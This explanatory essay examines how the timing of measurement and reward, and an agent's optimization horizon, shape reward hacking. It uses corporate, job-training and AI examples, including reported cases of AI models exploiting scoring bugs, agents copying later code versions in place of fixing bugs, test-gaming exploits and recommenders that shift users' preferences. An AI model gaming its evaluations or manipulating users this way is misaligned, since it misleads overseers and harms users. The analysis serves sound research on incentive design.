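# How the delay between an action and its measurement shapes reward exploitation

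## The time between an action, its measurement and its reward

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures and rewards in place of what they want. Shareholders want a firm that will still be worth a lot in twenty years, but nobody can measure that today, so boards reward reported earnings. AI developers want honest and useful models, but train them on scores from automatic tests, human raters or other models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that developers use proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because no simple formula captures a quality like truthfulness.

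Reward hacking, or gaming, means getting a high score on the proxy in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. Timing matters because someone has to decide when to measure, which results to count and when to give the reward. Changing the timing can turn a trick that raises the reward into one that lowers it.

### Why rewarding a proxy invites gaming

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot gets 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values that second result at 2. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore settle on the worse plan.

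The formal definition generalises this. J(π) is the total reward expected from a policy π, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that J(π) < J(π′) under the proxy but J(π) > J(π′) under the true reward. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom would have fixed the robot's case, because no plan with a higher score would then leave the owner worse off. Such fixes seldom work in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose among actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that reward all policies equally. The definition is strict, though, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other.

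Economists know the same problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper separates four mechanisms. First, picking the highest scores also picks errors that happened to raise them. Second, extreme scores tend to occur in unusual conditions, where the old link between score and goal no longer holds. Third, intervening on the score directly can break that link. Fourth, an agent with its own aims can exploit the measure, and this mechanism matters most for gaming. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the simplest form of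 this exploitation as a shift of effort from what the evaluator does not check to what it checks.

AI systems do this in practice. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent tester of AI models, describes systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions agents that were supposed to fix bugs in real software but instead searched the project's history for later versions of the code. The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

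### Five quantities that "long-term" can refer to

The standard human example is a manager who cuts maintenance to make this year's profit look better. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) reports a survey, begun in autumn 2003, that asked 401 senior financial executives what their companies might do if earnings seemed likely to miss a target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even at some loss of value. The executives also considered a hypothetical project that would return 16% to a firm whose capital costs 12%. Acceptance was 80% if the project left earnings exactly on target and 59% if it made the firm miss the target by ten cents a share.

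Only about a tenth of the executives approached replied, and they said what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Still, they had little apparent reason to exaggerate in this direction. The survey question grouped maintenance with other spending, but *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, lists deferred maintenance separately among the steps companies reported taking.

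The usual explanation is that such managers have "short-term incentives", but that phrase can refer to any of five quantities. An example with invented figures helps to distinguish them. A plant manager will receive a single bonus, which rises with the plant's measured profit. The manager skips a $100,000 overhaul due in January. In July of the second year the machine breaks down, and repairs and lost output cost $300,000, leaving the company $200,000 worse off than if it had paid for the overhaul.

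The *measurement lag* is the time from an action until someone measures its result. The accountants measure profit on 31 December of the first year, so the lag for the January decision is about twelve months. The *evaluation window* is the period over which results count toward the score. Here it runs from January to December, which is also twelve months. The lag and the window are often the same length, so people often treat them as the same thing. The *payment delay* is the time from the measurement until the agent receives the reward. The bonus arrives at the end of January, one month after the accountants finish.

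The *optimization horizon* is how far ahead the agent counts rewards when choosing an action, whether because of its training or its own interests. This manager cares about any money that will arrive within three years. *Task length* is the amount of work the agent does before anyone judges the result, which for the manager is looking after one machine. The same amount of work can take more or less time. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, measures task length by the number of lines of code in a reference solution.

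Each row of the table changes one of the five and leaves the other four alone.

| What changes | New arrangement | Effect of skipping the overhaul on the score | Does the manager gain by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As above | +$100,000 | Yes |
| Measurement lag, 12 to 24 months | The company counts the second year's profit and measures it at the end of that year | −$300,000 | No |
| Evaluation window, 12 to 3 months | The company counts only October to December of the first year | $0 | No |
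| Payment delay, 1 to 13 months | The company measures as before but holds the bonus for another year | +$100,000 | Yes, a year later |
| Optimization horizon, 3 years to 6 months | The manager cares only about money that arrives before July | +$100,000 | No, the bonus comes too late to matter |
| Task length, 1 to 40 machines | The manager makes many more decisions in the same year | +$100,000 for this overhaul | Yes, and there are more ways to do it |

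In the rows for measurement lag and payment delay, the bonus reaches the manager on the same day, at the end of January in the third year, and a company could call either arrangement "deferred pay". The cut is still profitable for the manager under payment delay but is a mistake under measurement lag, because only then can the breakdown change the amount. If the company may take money back after bad news, or pays in shares whose price moves in the meantime, the delay in payment is also partly a later measurement. Vesting, the point at which an executive gains full ownership of granted shares or options, often combines the two.

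In this case, the length of the window matters less than whether it includes both the gain and the harm. Counting only the last quarter removes the gain from skipping an overhaul in January, but the manager can then skip one that falls due in October. Counting only the second year overstates the damage because it leaves out the $100,000 saving. A window that covers both years, with the measurement at the end of the second, gives −$200,000, which is what the company actually lost.

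The bonus gives a manager who looks only six months ahead no reason to skip the overhaul, but also no reason to run the plant well. A longer horizon could also stop the manager from skipping the overhaul if the company paid a bonus every year on that year's profit. A manager looking thirteen months ahead would count only the first bonus, which skipping the overhaul raises, but one looking twenty-five months ahead would also count the second, which the breakdown lowers by more than the first was raised.

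With forty machines, the manager can skip an overhaul and move production away from the machine that is wearing out, so that its decline never shows up as lost output. The delay before measurement hasn't changed, but the manager has more decisions to combine during it.

### How reinforcement learning counts future rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy so that it collects more reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the field as the study of sequential decisions made under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. Time usually runs in steps, one per action, and the optimization horizon has a standard mathematical form.

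The agent's objective is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ

Here rₖ is the reward k steps ahead, with k = 0 for the immediate reward for the present action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 1 step for a discount factor of 0, where only the immediate reward counts, 10 steps for 0.9, and 100 steps for 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and one twenty steps away for about 12%.

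Raising the discount factor alone can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ². At a discount factor of 0.1, the right branch's return is 4.5, so the agent goes left. At 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent goes right. At 0.9 the agent gives nearly full weight to the loss, so the return falls back to 4.5 and the agent goes left again. The choice switches at discount factors of about 0.28 and 0.72, or effective horizons of roughly 1.4 and 3.6 steps.

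The right branch brings a gain first and a loss later, as skipping the overhaul does, and its total reward is zero. An agent that looks one step ahead never takes it. An agent with a slightly longer horizon does, but one with a still longer horizon does not. Whether lengthening the horizon discourages bad choices therefore depends on both the original length and the new one.

The discount factor does not determine the other four quantities. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 has an optimization horizon of one step, but it might learn from a reward that takes a panel of experts months to work out.

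### Single-step and multi-step exploits

Exploits also differ in how many actions they need. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step exploits. A single-step exploit is one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. A multi-step exploit includes at least two actions that are all needed for the high reward, so none of them earns it alone. The paper is named after its training method, which has an agent optimize only the reward for its next action.

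They illustrate single-step and multi-step exploits with one programming task. An AI agent first writes tests for a program and receives a reward if the tests are valid and correct, however little they cover. It then writes the program and receives a reward for each test the program passes. In the single-step exploit, the agent cheats only in the second turn, by writing code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. In the multi-step exploit, the agent writes correct but very easy tests in the first turn, then a trivial program that passes them in the second. The easy tests would give the agent no advantage if it then wrote a proper program, and the trivial program would fail a serious set of tests.

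The story of the cobra bounty has the same structure. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred the snakes to kill them. Breeding earned nothing until the snakes were killed, but it let people earn far more from the bounty than they could have otherwise.

For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or some response from its surroundings that it can take into account. Designers therefore have some influence over where a step ends. If the programming agent had to hand in its tests and program together, with no response in between, the same trick would be a single-step exploit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step exploits can be much harder to detect, partly because there are so many possible sequences of actions, and partly because an early action can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

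The number of steps in an exploit is separate from how long its damage takes to appear. Skipping the overhaul is a single-step exploit even though the machine runs for another eighteen months. A later measurement can catch it, but shortening the optimization horizon to one action would not prevent it if the reward for that action still reflects the first year's profit. A shorter horizon would do much more to prevent the exploit in which easy tests are followed by a trivial program, because an agent that ignores the second reward gains nothing from preparing for it.

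Lengthening or shortening each of these five quantities may affect gaming differently, and in practice several often change together. A company that delays an executive's shares may change both the payment delay and the measurement lag. A decision market, whose prices forecast the result of each option and guide the choice between them, needs a date on which to measure that result, and traders must wait until then for their money. A change in timing that makes gaming harder helps only if it still rewards honest work. For the manager who looks only six months ahead, the bonus encourages neither gaming nor honest work.

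## What is gained and lost by measuring later

When the plant manager's measurement moved from the end of the first year to the end of the second, skipping the overhaul became a mistake, because the machine broke down in between. The main argument for a longer measurement lag is that it gives bad consequences time to appear and cosmetic gains time to fade. Good consequences can also take time to appear. For example, a worker on a training course may earn less than usual for months before the course raises their pay.

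Measuring later also has drawbacks. Other events affect the result in the meantime, so the score depends more on luck. An agent that cares less about distant rewards has less reason to work for them, and the system's designers take longer to learn whether it works. The agent also has more time to tamper, which means changing the measuring device or the judge instead of the thing being measured. The plant manager could use an extra year to maintain the machines or to get a friend appointed as auditor.

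### Three strategies over time

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. An agent chooses one of three strategies today, and someone measures the result once, t years later.

- Honest work shows a score of 10(1 − 2^(−t)). It shows nothing at first, 5 after one year and 7.5 after two, and it approaches 10.
- A cosmetic action shows 8·2^(−t). It starts at 8 and loses half its value every year.
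- Preparing to tamper yields 12(1 − 0.9^t) on average. The agent has a 10% chance each year of gaining control of the measurement, and the score is 12 once it does.

Honest work overtakes the cosmetic action when 10(1 − 2^(−t)) equals 8·2^(−t), at about 0.85 years. By year five it scores 9.7, against 0.25 for the cosmetic action and 4.9 for tampering. After that, honest work's score can rise only slightly, but the chance of successful tampering keeps growing, and tampering overtakes honest work at about 17 years. Honest work therefore scores highest when measured between 0.85 and 17 years. Its lead over the next best strategy is largest at 2.9 years, near the early end of that range.

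The range shrinks quickly if tampering gets easier:

| Yearly chance of gaining control | Honest work scores highest | Date of its largest lead | Size of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 to 17 years | 2.9 years | 5.5 |
| 20% | 0.85 to 7.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.2 |
| 30% | 0.85 to 4.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.85 to 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.2 |
| 50% | Never | None | None |

Above a chance of roughly 42% a year, no measurement date works, because tampering overtakes honest work before honest work overtakes the cosmetic action. The designer could instead make tampering harder or less rewarding. The upper limit exists only because a tampered score of 12 is more than honest work can earn. If the designer capped tampered scores at 9, honest work would beat tampering at every date for all the chances in the table.

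Impatience reduces the value of all three scores by the same proportion, so their order stays the same, but honest work may stop being worth the effort. Suppose the agent receives its score as pay on the day of the measurement, has a discount factor of 0.8 per year, and considers the effort of honest work equivalent to losing 3 units of pay. The honest score is worth 4.8 today if it is measured after two years, 3.2 after five and 1.1 after ten. If the delay is longer than about 5.3 years, the agent would rather do nothing than work honestly, even though honest work would still earn the highest score at delays up to a decade longer.

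The formulas leave out noise. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how fast it grows, using eight randomised trials of programmes in poorer countries, such as cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. It used a statistical model to predict each programme's later effects from its early results, over gaps of 1 to 20 years, and compared the predictions with what happened. Because long-range questions might be easier or harder than short-range ones, it also compared predictions of the same result from different amounts of early data, such as a ten-year effect predicted from two years of data and from six. The error grew gradually as the gap lengthened, roughly in a straight line, although the data could not rule out a curve.

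Rethink Priorities also used a formula for how far to trust a noisy estimate. A judge who expected no effect should multiply the estimate by 1/(1 + n/p), where n is the variance of the noise and p is the variance of the judge's prior beliefs. When the two are equal, the judge should believe half the estimated effect. The multiplier falls as noise grows with distance in time.

Measuring later makes a reward depend more on luck, because an agent choosing an action today can predict its ten-year result less well than its two-year result. But measuring later also leaves the designer with less to guess. A designer who cares about year ten and measures in year two has to guess what will happen in the remaining eight years.

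### Choosing the payment date

*Only Time Will Tell*, by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), models how an employer chooses when to pay an agent, balancing the information gained by waiting against the agent's impatience. At time 0, the agent takes one action that the employer can't see. The action is either careful or careless, and being careful takes more effort. Signals about the action, such as profits, loan defaults or annual reviews, then arrive over time. The employer commits in advance to a contract that pays according to the signals so far, but can't fine the agent. The agent discounts future money more heavily than the employer does, so the employer must promise more to make a later payment worth the same to the agent.

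The 2019 working-paper version measures how strongly a record of signals points to careful work by

1 − p(careless)/p(careful)

where each p is the probability of that record after that action. A record that is equally likely either way scores 0, and one that only careful work could produce scores 1. Informativeness, I(t), is the highest score that any record up to date t can reach. It never falls as time passes, because the employer can always ignore new signals. A single late signal may be noisier than an early one, but the full history is at least as informative as the early part alone.

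If the agent doesn't mind risk, the employer does best by paying a bonus only after the record that points most strongly to careful work. A careless agent would lose a fraction I(t) of the bonus's expected value. That loss must be at least as large as the extra effort of being careful, Δk, so the expected value of the bonus must be at least Δk/I(t). Waiting reduces this amount but makes each unit of it more expensive. If Δr is the gap between the two discount rates, the employer's total cost is

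Δk · e^(Δr·t) / I(t)

The cheapest date maximises e^(−Δr·t)·I(t). At that date, informativeness I(t) is growing at a proportional rate of Δr, so waiting slightly longer costs as much as it saves. This holds when the job is already attractive enough for the agent to accept.

In one of the paper's examples, an asset fails at a rate of 1 a year after careful work and 2 a year after careless work. The employer pays the bonus only if the asset has not failed by date t, and I(t) is 1 − e^(−t). With a discount-rate gap of 10% a year, chosen here for illustration, paying after six months costs the employer 2.7 times the cost of the extra effort. This falls to 1.4 times at 2.4 years, the best date, and rises to 1.7 times at five years. With a gap of 50%, the best date is 1.1 years.

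Another example shows how an early measurement can reward the wrong action. The undesired action has a 50% chance of success in every period. The desired action has a 33% chance in the first period and 56% in the second, and its chances keep rising. Success in the first period is therefore evidence of the undesired action, and an employer who pays a bonus for it would encourage that action. Over two periods, the strongest evidence of the desired action is a failure followed by a success.

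If the agent has good offers elsewhere, the employer must pay well in any case. It then has less to gain from waiting for better information, so the best contract pays sooner. Sometimes the best contract splits the pay into an early part that makes the job attractive and a later part that depends on later information. If the agent dislikes risk, the contract spreads pay over more dates and requires better results to earn the same amount later.

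The agent in the model can't tamper with the signals, because they are verifiable and it acts only once, before any of them arrive. The model therefore has no equivalent of the 17-year limit in the invented example. If tampering were possible, the claim that the employer never learns less from a longer record would hold only if the employer kept early results somewhere the agent couldn't change them.

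Acting only once is also a strong assumption. Most agents keep acting until the day of the measurement, so a later date filters out only the cosmetic actions they take early. In the invented example, a cosmetic action taken the day before the measurement would have almost no time to fade and would show almost the full 8, whether the official delay was one year or twenty.

### Local agencies that chose their own date

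The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) set up a US federal programme that trained disadvantaged workers through local agencies. Agencies that met performance standards received extra money for their budgets, but not for staff bonuses. In the programme's first decade, the most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency closed their case. The agency could choose that day, up to 90 days after the training ended.

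Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how agencies used this freedom. An agency maximises its score by closing the case of anyone with a job as soon as training ends, and keeping the others open until they find work or the 90 days run out. Records from a large national study of the programme fitted this pattern. Their chapter in Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues' *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011) puts the measured employment rate at 58.3%, compared with the 47.0% it would have been if the agencies had reported everyone on the last day of training.

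Some of those 11.3 points came from people who actually found work in the following weeks. Measuring everyone at a later date would have counted them too, but it would also have recorded job losses. About a quarter of the trainees who had a job when their case closed were no longer in the same job three months later. Agencies could record each person's result at the best moment because they, not the government, chose the length of the lag.

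Agencies also had to decide how many unemployed trainees' cases to close before the programme year ended. To use invented figures, suppose an agency has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with a job, and needs a 60% employment rate to win an award. It has 20 unemployed people who have finished training but whose cases are still open. It can close ten of those cases and end the year at exactly 60%, leaving the other ten for next year. If 75 people had found jobs, it could close all 20 cases and still win the award. If only 55 had, it could no longer win, so it would again do best to close all 20 and start the next year without them.

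Training agencies closed the cases of unemployed people sooner when training had ended in the last three months of the programme year, and sooner still if the agency was well above or well below its performance standard. Courty and Marschke call this "accounting manipulation" if it changes only the figures. But training raised people's earnings less at agencies that used these tactics more. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less from it. Agencies that manipulated dates may have been worse in other ways, but general poor management doesn't explain the June pattern as easily.

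In the early 1990s the Department of Labor began to measure results three months after a case closed. Marschke's analysis, which the chapter summarises, found that this seemed to encourage the kinds of intensive training that raise earnings in the long run. The department had also dropped a measure of cost per trainee, which worked against this effect because agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, the most expensive of the main types and the one that raised earnings least.

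There are also signs that agencies responded to the later date by offering "quick fixes", such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the follow-up. These allowances can help the people who get them, but they use money that could have paid for longer-lasting help. Agencies were still gaming the measure, though the new tactic was probably less wasteful than holding cases open.

### Short-run scores and long-run effects

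The three-month measure was still short compared with a working life. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in an earlier paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, tested whether such scores could stand in for long-run effects. The national study had randomly offered some applicants a place and turned others away, so they could measure the programme's effect as the difference in later earnings between the two groups.

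The researchers divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and recent work. For each group, they estimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, and compared that effect with the group's average score on the official measures. If the scores were good proxies for the programme's effect, the groups with the highest scores would also have benefited most.

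The measures mostly did not predict effects on later earnings. The correlation was close to zero, and no measure explained more than about 12% of the variation between groups. In some cases, higher scores were associated with smaller effects. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly pay when a case closed was associated with an effect on 18-month earnings that was $578 smaller. The clearest evidence for the measures came from men, among whom each extra percentage point in work at the three-month follow-up was associated with an effect on 30-month earnings that was about $187 larger. Both results fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

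Measuring at three months did not reliably improve the prediction. The 2011 book, which reprints the analysis, describes the fit as nearly always worse at three months than at closing, but its table shows a worse fit in ten of sixteen comparisons and a better fit in six.

The job-training agencies' scores counted whether trainees had jobs, not whether the programme had helped them get one. A trainee who would have found work anyway raised an agency's score as much as one who owed the job to the training. Measuring later does not correct this, but a control group does, because it shows what would have happened without the programme. Timing matters for a different reason. Good training sometimes leads people to take further courses, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later, so measuring early makes a success look like a failure.

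Of six further studies that the book reviews, four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. The most favourable study concerned a programme that trained women on welfare for home health care. Results after three and six months predicted long-run effects better than results at the end of training, but six months was hardly better than three. Early results were less likely to mislead because the programme offered one kind of training for one kind of job.

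The JTPA analysis examined whom the agencies accepted, so it can't show whether the standards made staff work harder. It also can't show the effect of a lag of several years, because it compared measuring outcomes when a case closed with measuring them only 13 weeks later.

Programme managers had practical reasons for not waiting that long. Heckman and colleagues explain that feedback arriving years after a decision is of little use for short-term management. Estimating what people would have earned without the programme is also slow, expensive and open to dispute over method. As a compromise, they propose using long studies to find out which early measures predict lasting effects, and rewarding agencies on those measures. By Goodhart's law, however, a chosen measure may stop predicting lasting effects once agencies start to aim for it.

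An agency can also improve the result it is rewarded for without improving later results. Koning and Heinrich (2013) compared providers of employment programmes as their contracts gradually moved from partly to fully performance-based pay. For people who were already fairly easy to place, the change seems to have led to more job placements but not longer-lasting jobs.

### What happens at the edge of a window

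Private companies show the same year-end effects as the training agencies. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) separated these effects from seasonal demand by comparing companies whose financial years end in different months. Beyond ordinary seasonal changes, manufacturers' sales rose towards the end of each company's own financial year and dropped at the start of the next. Steenburgh describes the pattern as a rise in reported revenue in the fourth quarter and a dip in the first.

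Salespeople's incentive to pull orders forward depends more on how they are paid than on the length of the measurement window. Suppose a salesperson gets a $10,000 bonus for selling $1 million in a calendar year and has reached $950,000 by mid-December. A customer plans to order $60,000 of goods in January. The salesperson offers a 10% discount to bring the order into December, reaches $1,004,000 and earns the bonus. The company loses $6,000 on the order and pays a bonus for a sale it would have made anyway. With a flat 1% commission and no bonus, the same discount would only cut the salesperson's commission from $600 to $540.

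Larkin's *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014) documents this behaviour at a software company, where salespeople timed deals and gave discounts to earn higher commission in a particular quarter. According to Courty and Marschke's review, Healy found in 1985 that managers whose pay was tied to annual income thresholds smoothed their pay between years by choosing when to report income.

Not all of a year-end rise in sales is gaming. A salesperson may work harder in December because the target is close, and the company may gain from that, but it gains little if the effort only makes up for a slow spring. Company-level sales figures like Oyer's make it hard to distinguish extra effort from orders that would have come a few weeks later anyway.

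A longer measurement window doesn't necessarily reduce gaming. Moving from one-year to two-year targets halves the number of deadlines, but if the bonus also doubles, the salesperson has twice as much to gain from manipulating the results at each one. Company boards create a similar incentive when they let executives sell a large block of shares on a single date.

### Rolling windows, random dates and criteria chosen afterwards

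A rolling window replaces one annual total with, for example, a twelve-month total at the end of every month. The salesperson's early order would raise the total for December, leave the next eleven unchanged because they include both December and January, and lower the total for the following December. If pay were proportional to each total, the salesperson would gain a little once and lose it a year later, and would still have given away the discount.

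Rolling windows also treat delayed harm more fairly. The plant manager's saving of $100,000 would appear in twelve monthly totals, and so would the $300,000 loss eighteen months later. The manager would lose by skipping the overhaul, but only if still in the job when the machine broke down. Monthly bonus thresholds would weaken the remedy by replacing one large deadline with twelve small ones. This is all arithmetic, and people might respond to a rolling window in ways it doesn't account for.

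Random dates make it harder to use a different kind of trick, exploiting the timing of the measurement. If the Department of Labor had drawn a day at random from the 90 days after each person's training, agencies couldn't have waited for the best moment. A transport allowance that kept someone employed on one known day would also have lost most of its value. To raise its expected score, an agency would have had to keep people in work for more of the period, which is closer to the programme's aim. The drawback is extra noise, especially for small agencies, where a few unlucky draws could decide an award.

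Randomizing the measurement date does much less against an action whose effect fades with age. In the invented example, honest work scores 5 and the cosmetic action 4 when measured at exactly one year. If the date is instead drawn evenly from the first two years, the average delay is the same, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.3. Honest work's lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.3 because the early dates help the cosmetic action more than the late ones help honest work. If the date is drawn from the first year alone, the cosmetic action's expected score is 5.8 and honest work's is 2.8. A random date can stop an agent from preparing for a particular day, but the range of dates still has to be late enough for the results of honest work to show.

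Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, considers a broader use of chance, in which the designer randomises the weights on different measures or the formula for the reward. An agent that doesn't know which measure will count has less to gain from exploiting any one of them. Manheim argues from examples and doesn't test the idea in an experiment. Manheim also acknowledges that random weights match the real goal less closely than well-chosen ones, and that people may see the result as unfair or find the system too confusing to motivate them.

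The designer can go further and choose the criteria only after the agent has acted. The designer can then look at the results, spot a trick that nobody foresaw and refuse to reward it. In JTPA, officials could have noticed that some jobs ended soon after the cases closed and excluded those jobs from the score. But agents then have to trust whoever chooses the criteria, and Manheim warns that such discretion can lead to favouritism or corruption. Choosing criteria late also delays feedback and gives agents time to tamper with the choice, since influencing the person who will pick the criteria may be easier than altering the results.

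Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's theory of the best payment date assumes that the employer commits to a contract in advance. The late bonus motivates careful work only because the agent expects to receive it. But an agent who suspects that the employer will find a reason not to pay will value the bonus less, just as an impatient agent would.

Manheim suggests ways to limit the designer's discretion. The designer could publish a full list of measures at the start and decide afterwards only which to drop or how much weight to give each. An uninvolved third party could make that decision, or the designer could commit beforehand to a random draw. Agents would then know what kinds of results could earn a reward, but they wouldn't know which would be worth faking.

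## How the optimization horizon changes which exploits pay

The job-training agencies gamed their measure by choosing when to record results. An agent scored by people's clicks or ratings can also change the people. A video site can get more clicks by finding videos its users like or by gradually changing the users so that they click more. Changing the people who provide the score is a form of tampering, and whether the agent gains from it depends on its optimization horizon.

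*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) separates three effects of lengthening an agent's optimization horizon. A longer horizon puts more kinds of influence on people within the agent's reach, gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost in exerting it, and exposes more of its long-term harm. The paper uses these effects to reconcile conflicting advice from earlier research. Some researchers wanted to keep agents short-sighted so that they would have no reason to change people for the sake of later reward. Others had found agents that influenced people even with a horizon of one step, or thought that a longer horizon would remove some kinds of influence.

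### When influence repays its cost

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's ratings depend on their current preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's actions can change these, and the person may then rate the same action differently. The agent's score for each step is the person's rating at that moment. Recommender systems that learn from clicks work roughly like this.

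In this model, an agent influences someone if the person's state of mind develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. This includes side effects, so an agent can influence someone without planning to. The agent has an incentive to influence someone if every policy with the highest possible score involves influence.

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob rates being left alone at +10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates the next one at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old views. The system adds up the ratings within its horizon and ignores later ones.

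| Horizon, in steps | Score for leaving Bob alone | Score for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Compared with leaving Bob alone, influencing him earns the agent 110 fewer points in the first step and 90 more in every later one. Influencing him therefore earns more in total if the horizon is at least three steps. If the agent instead discounts its rewards over an endless series of steps, influencing him earns more when the discount factor is above 0.55, which is an effective horizon of about 2.2 steps.

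Bob initially wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. A longer horizon gives this preference less weight, because Bob gives every rating after the first as a believer.

To prevent influence at every horizon, Bob would have to lower his first rating as the horizon grew. So it isn't enough to reply that he would have rated the first step much lower than −100 if the conversion were really so bad. The converted Bob could also respond by raising his own ratings, and neither would have a natural place to stop.

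Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad she was nudged and wants more nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the system that converts Bob. We can calculate from the numbers when influence increases reward, but not whether it is reward hacking, which depends on whether the designer would reject it.

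### When a longer horizon exposes the harm

A misleading clickbait headline, by contrast, gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later. To illustrate Carroll and colleagues' version with invented numbers, suppose a trusting user gives 2 points for a real news story and 3 for clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the user becomes permanently disillusioned and gives 0 for news and −1 for clickbait.

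An agent with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait, which earns 3, over news, which earns 2. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 in total, while news followed by clickbait earns 5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait still earns 3, while showing news throughout earns 20.

The best ten-step plan earns 21 by showing nine news stories and then clickbait, because at the last step the agent has no later clicks to lose. This happens when the horizon is a fixed period, such as one session on a website. It resembles the salesperson's problem in December, when the cost of an early order falls in the next year. If the agent instead makes a new two-step plan at every step, it never shows clickbait, because each plan puts news first and clickbait second. A designer who wants a longer horizon to prevent clickbait therefore has to avoid giving the agent a last step, or assign a value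 to the state the agent leaves at the end of the period.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. A longer horizon discourages clickbait because the harm eventually lowers the score, but it fails in Bob's case because the harm raises the score. If the harm never changes the proxy, for example because disillusioned users keep clicking out of habit, a longer horizon doesn't affect whether the agent avoids that harm.

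A longer horizon may also replace one exploit with another. An agent can discover clickbait with a horizon of one step, but making a user addicted may take many steps, and during training an agent can't carry out a plan that needs more steps than its horizon allows. A site that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore make it possible for the agent to addict users and be rewarded for it. Carroll and colleagues present this case as hypothetical and say it is still unclear whether real recommender systems discover such harmful long-term strategies. Newer AI agents can at least attempt long exploits. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of coding agents on very large software tasks, several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more, although none earned a reward.

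### Why no horizon is always safe

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every best policy for an agent involves influencing a person's state of mind once the horizon is long enough. In their setting, nothing happens by chance, and the person has two possible states of mind. Only a particular action by the agent can move the person from the first to the second, and the person can never go back. The result holds if the agent can reach a situation where that action is available and, after influencing the person, can earn a higher average reward per step in the long run than it ever could without influence.

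Influence can produce a net gain over a long enough horizon because the initial loss is fixed, while the gain keeps accumulating. If influence loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 1 point per step, it comes out ahead after a little over 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't specify the horizon at which this happens, and its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can return to his old views, but influence produces a net gain there too.

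If the gains from influence fade, influence may increase total reward only at intermediate horizons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent that leaves the person alone earns 1 point per step. An agent that influences the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that.

| Horizon, in steps | Total without influence | Total with influence |
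|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

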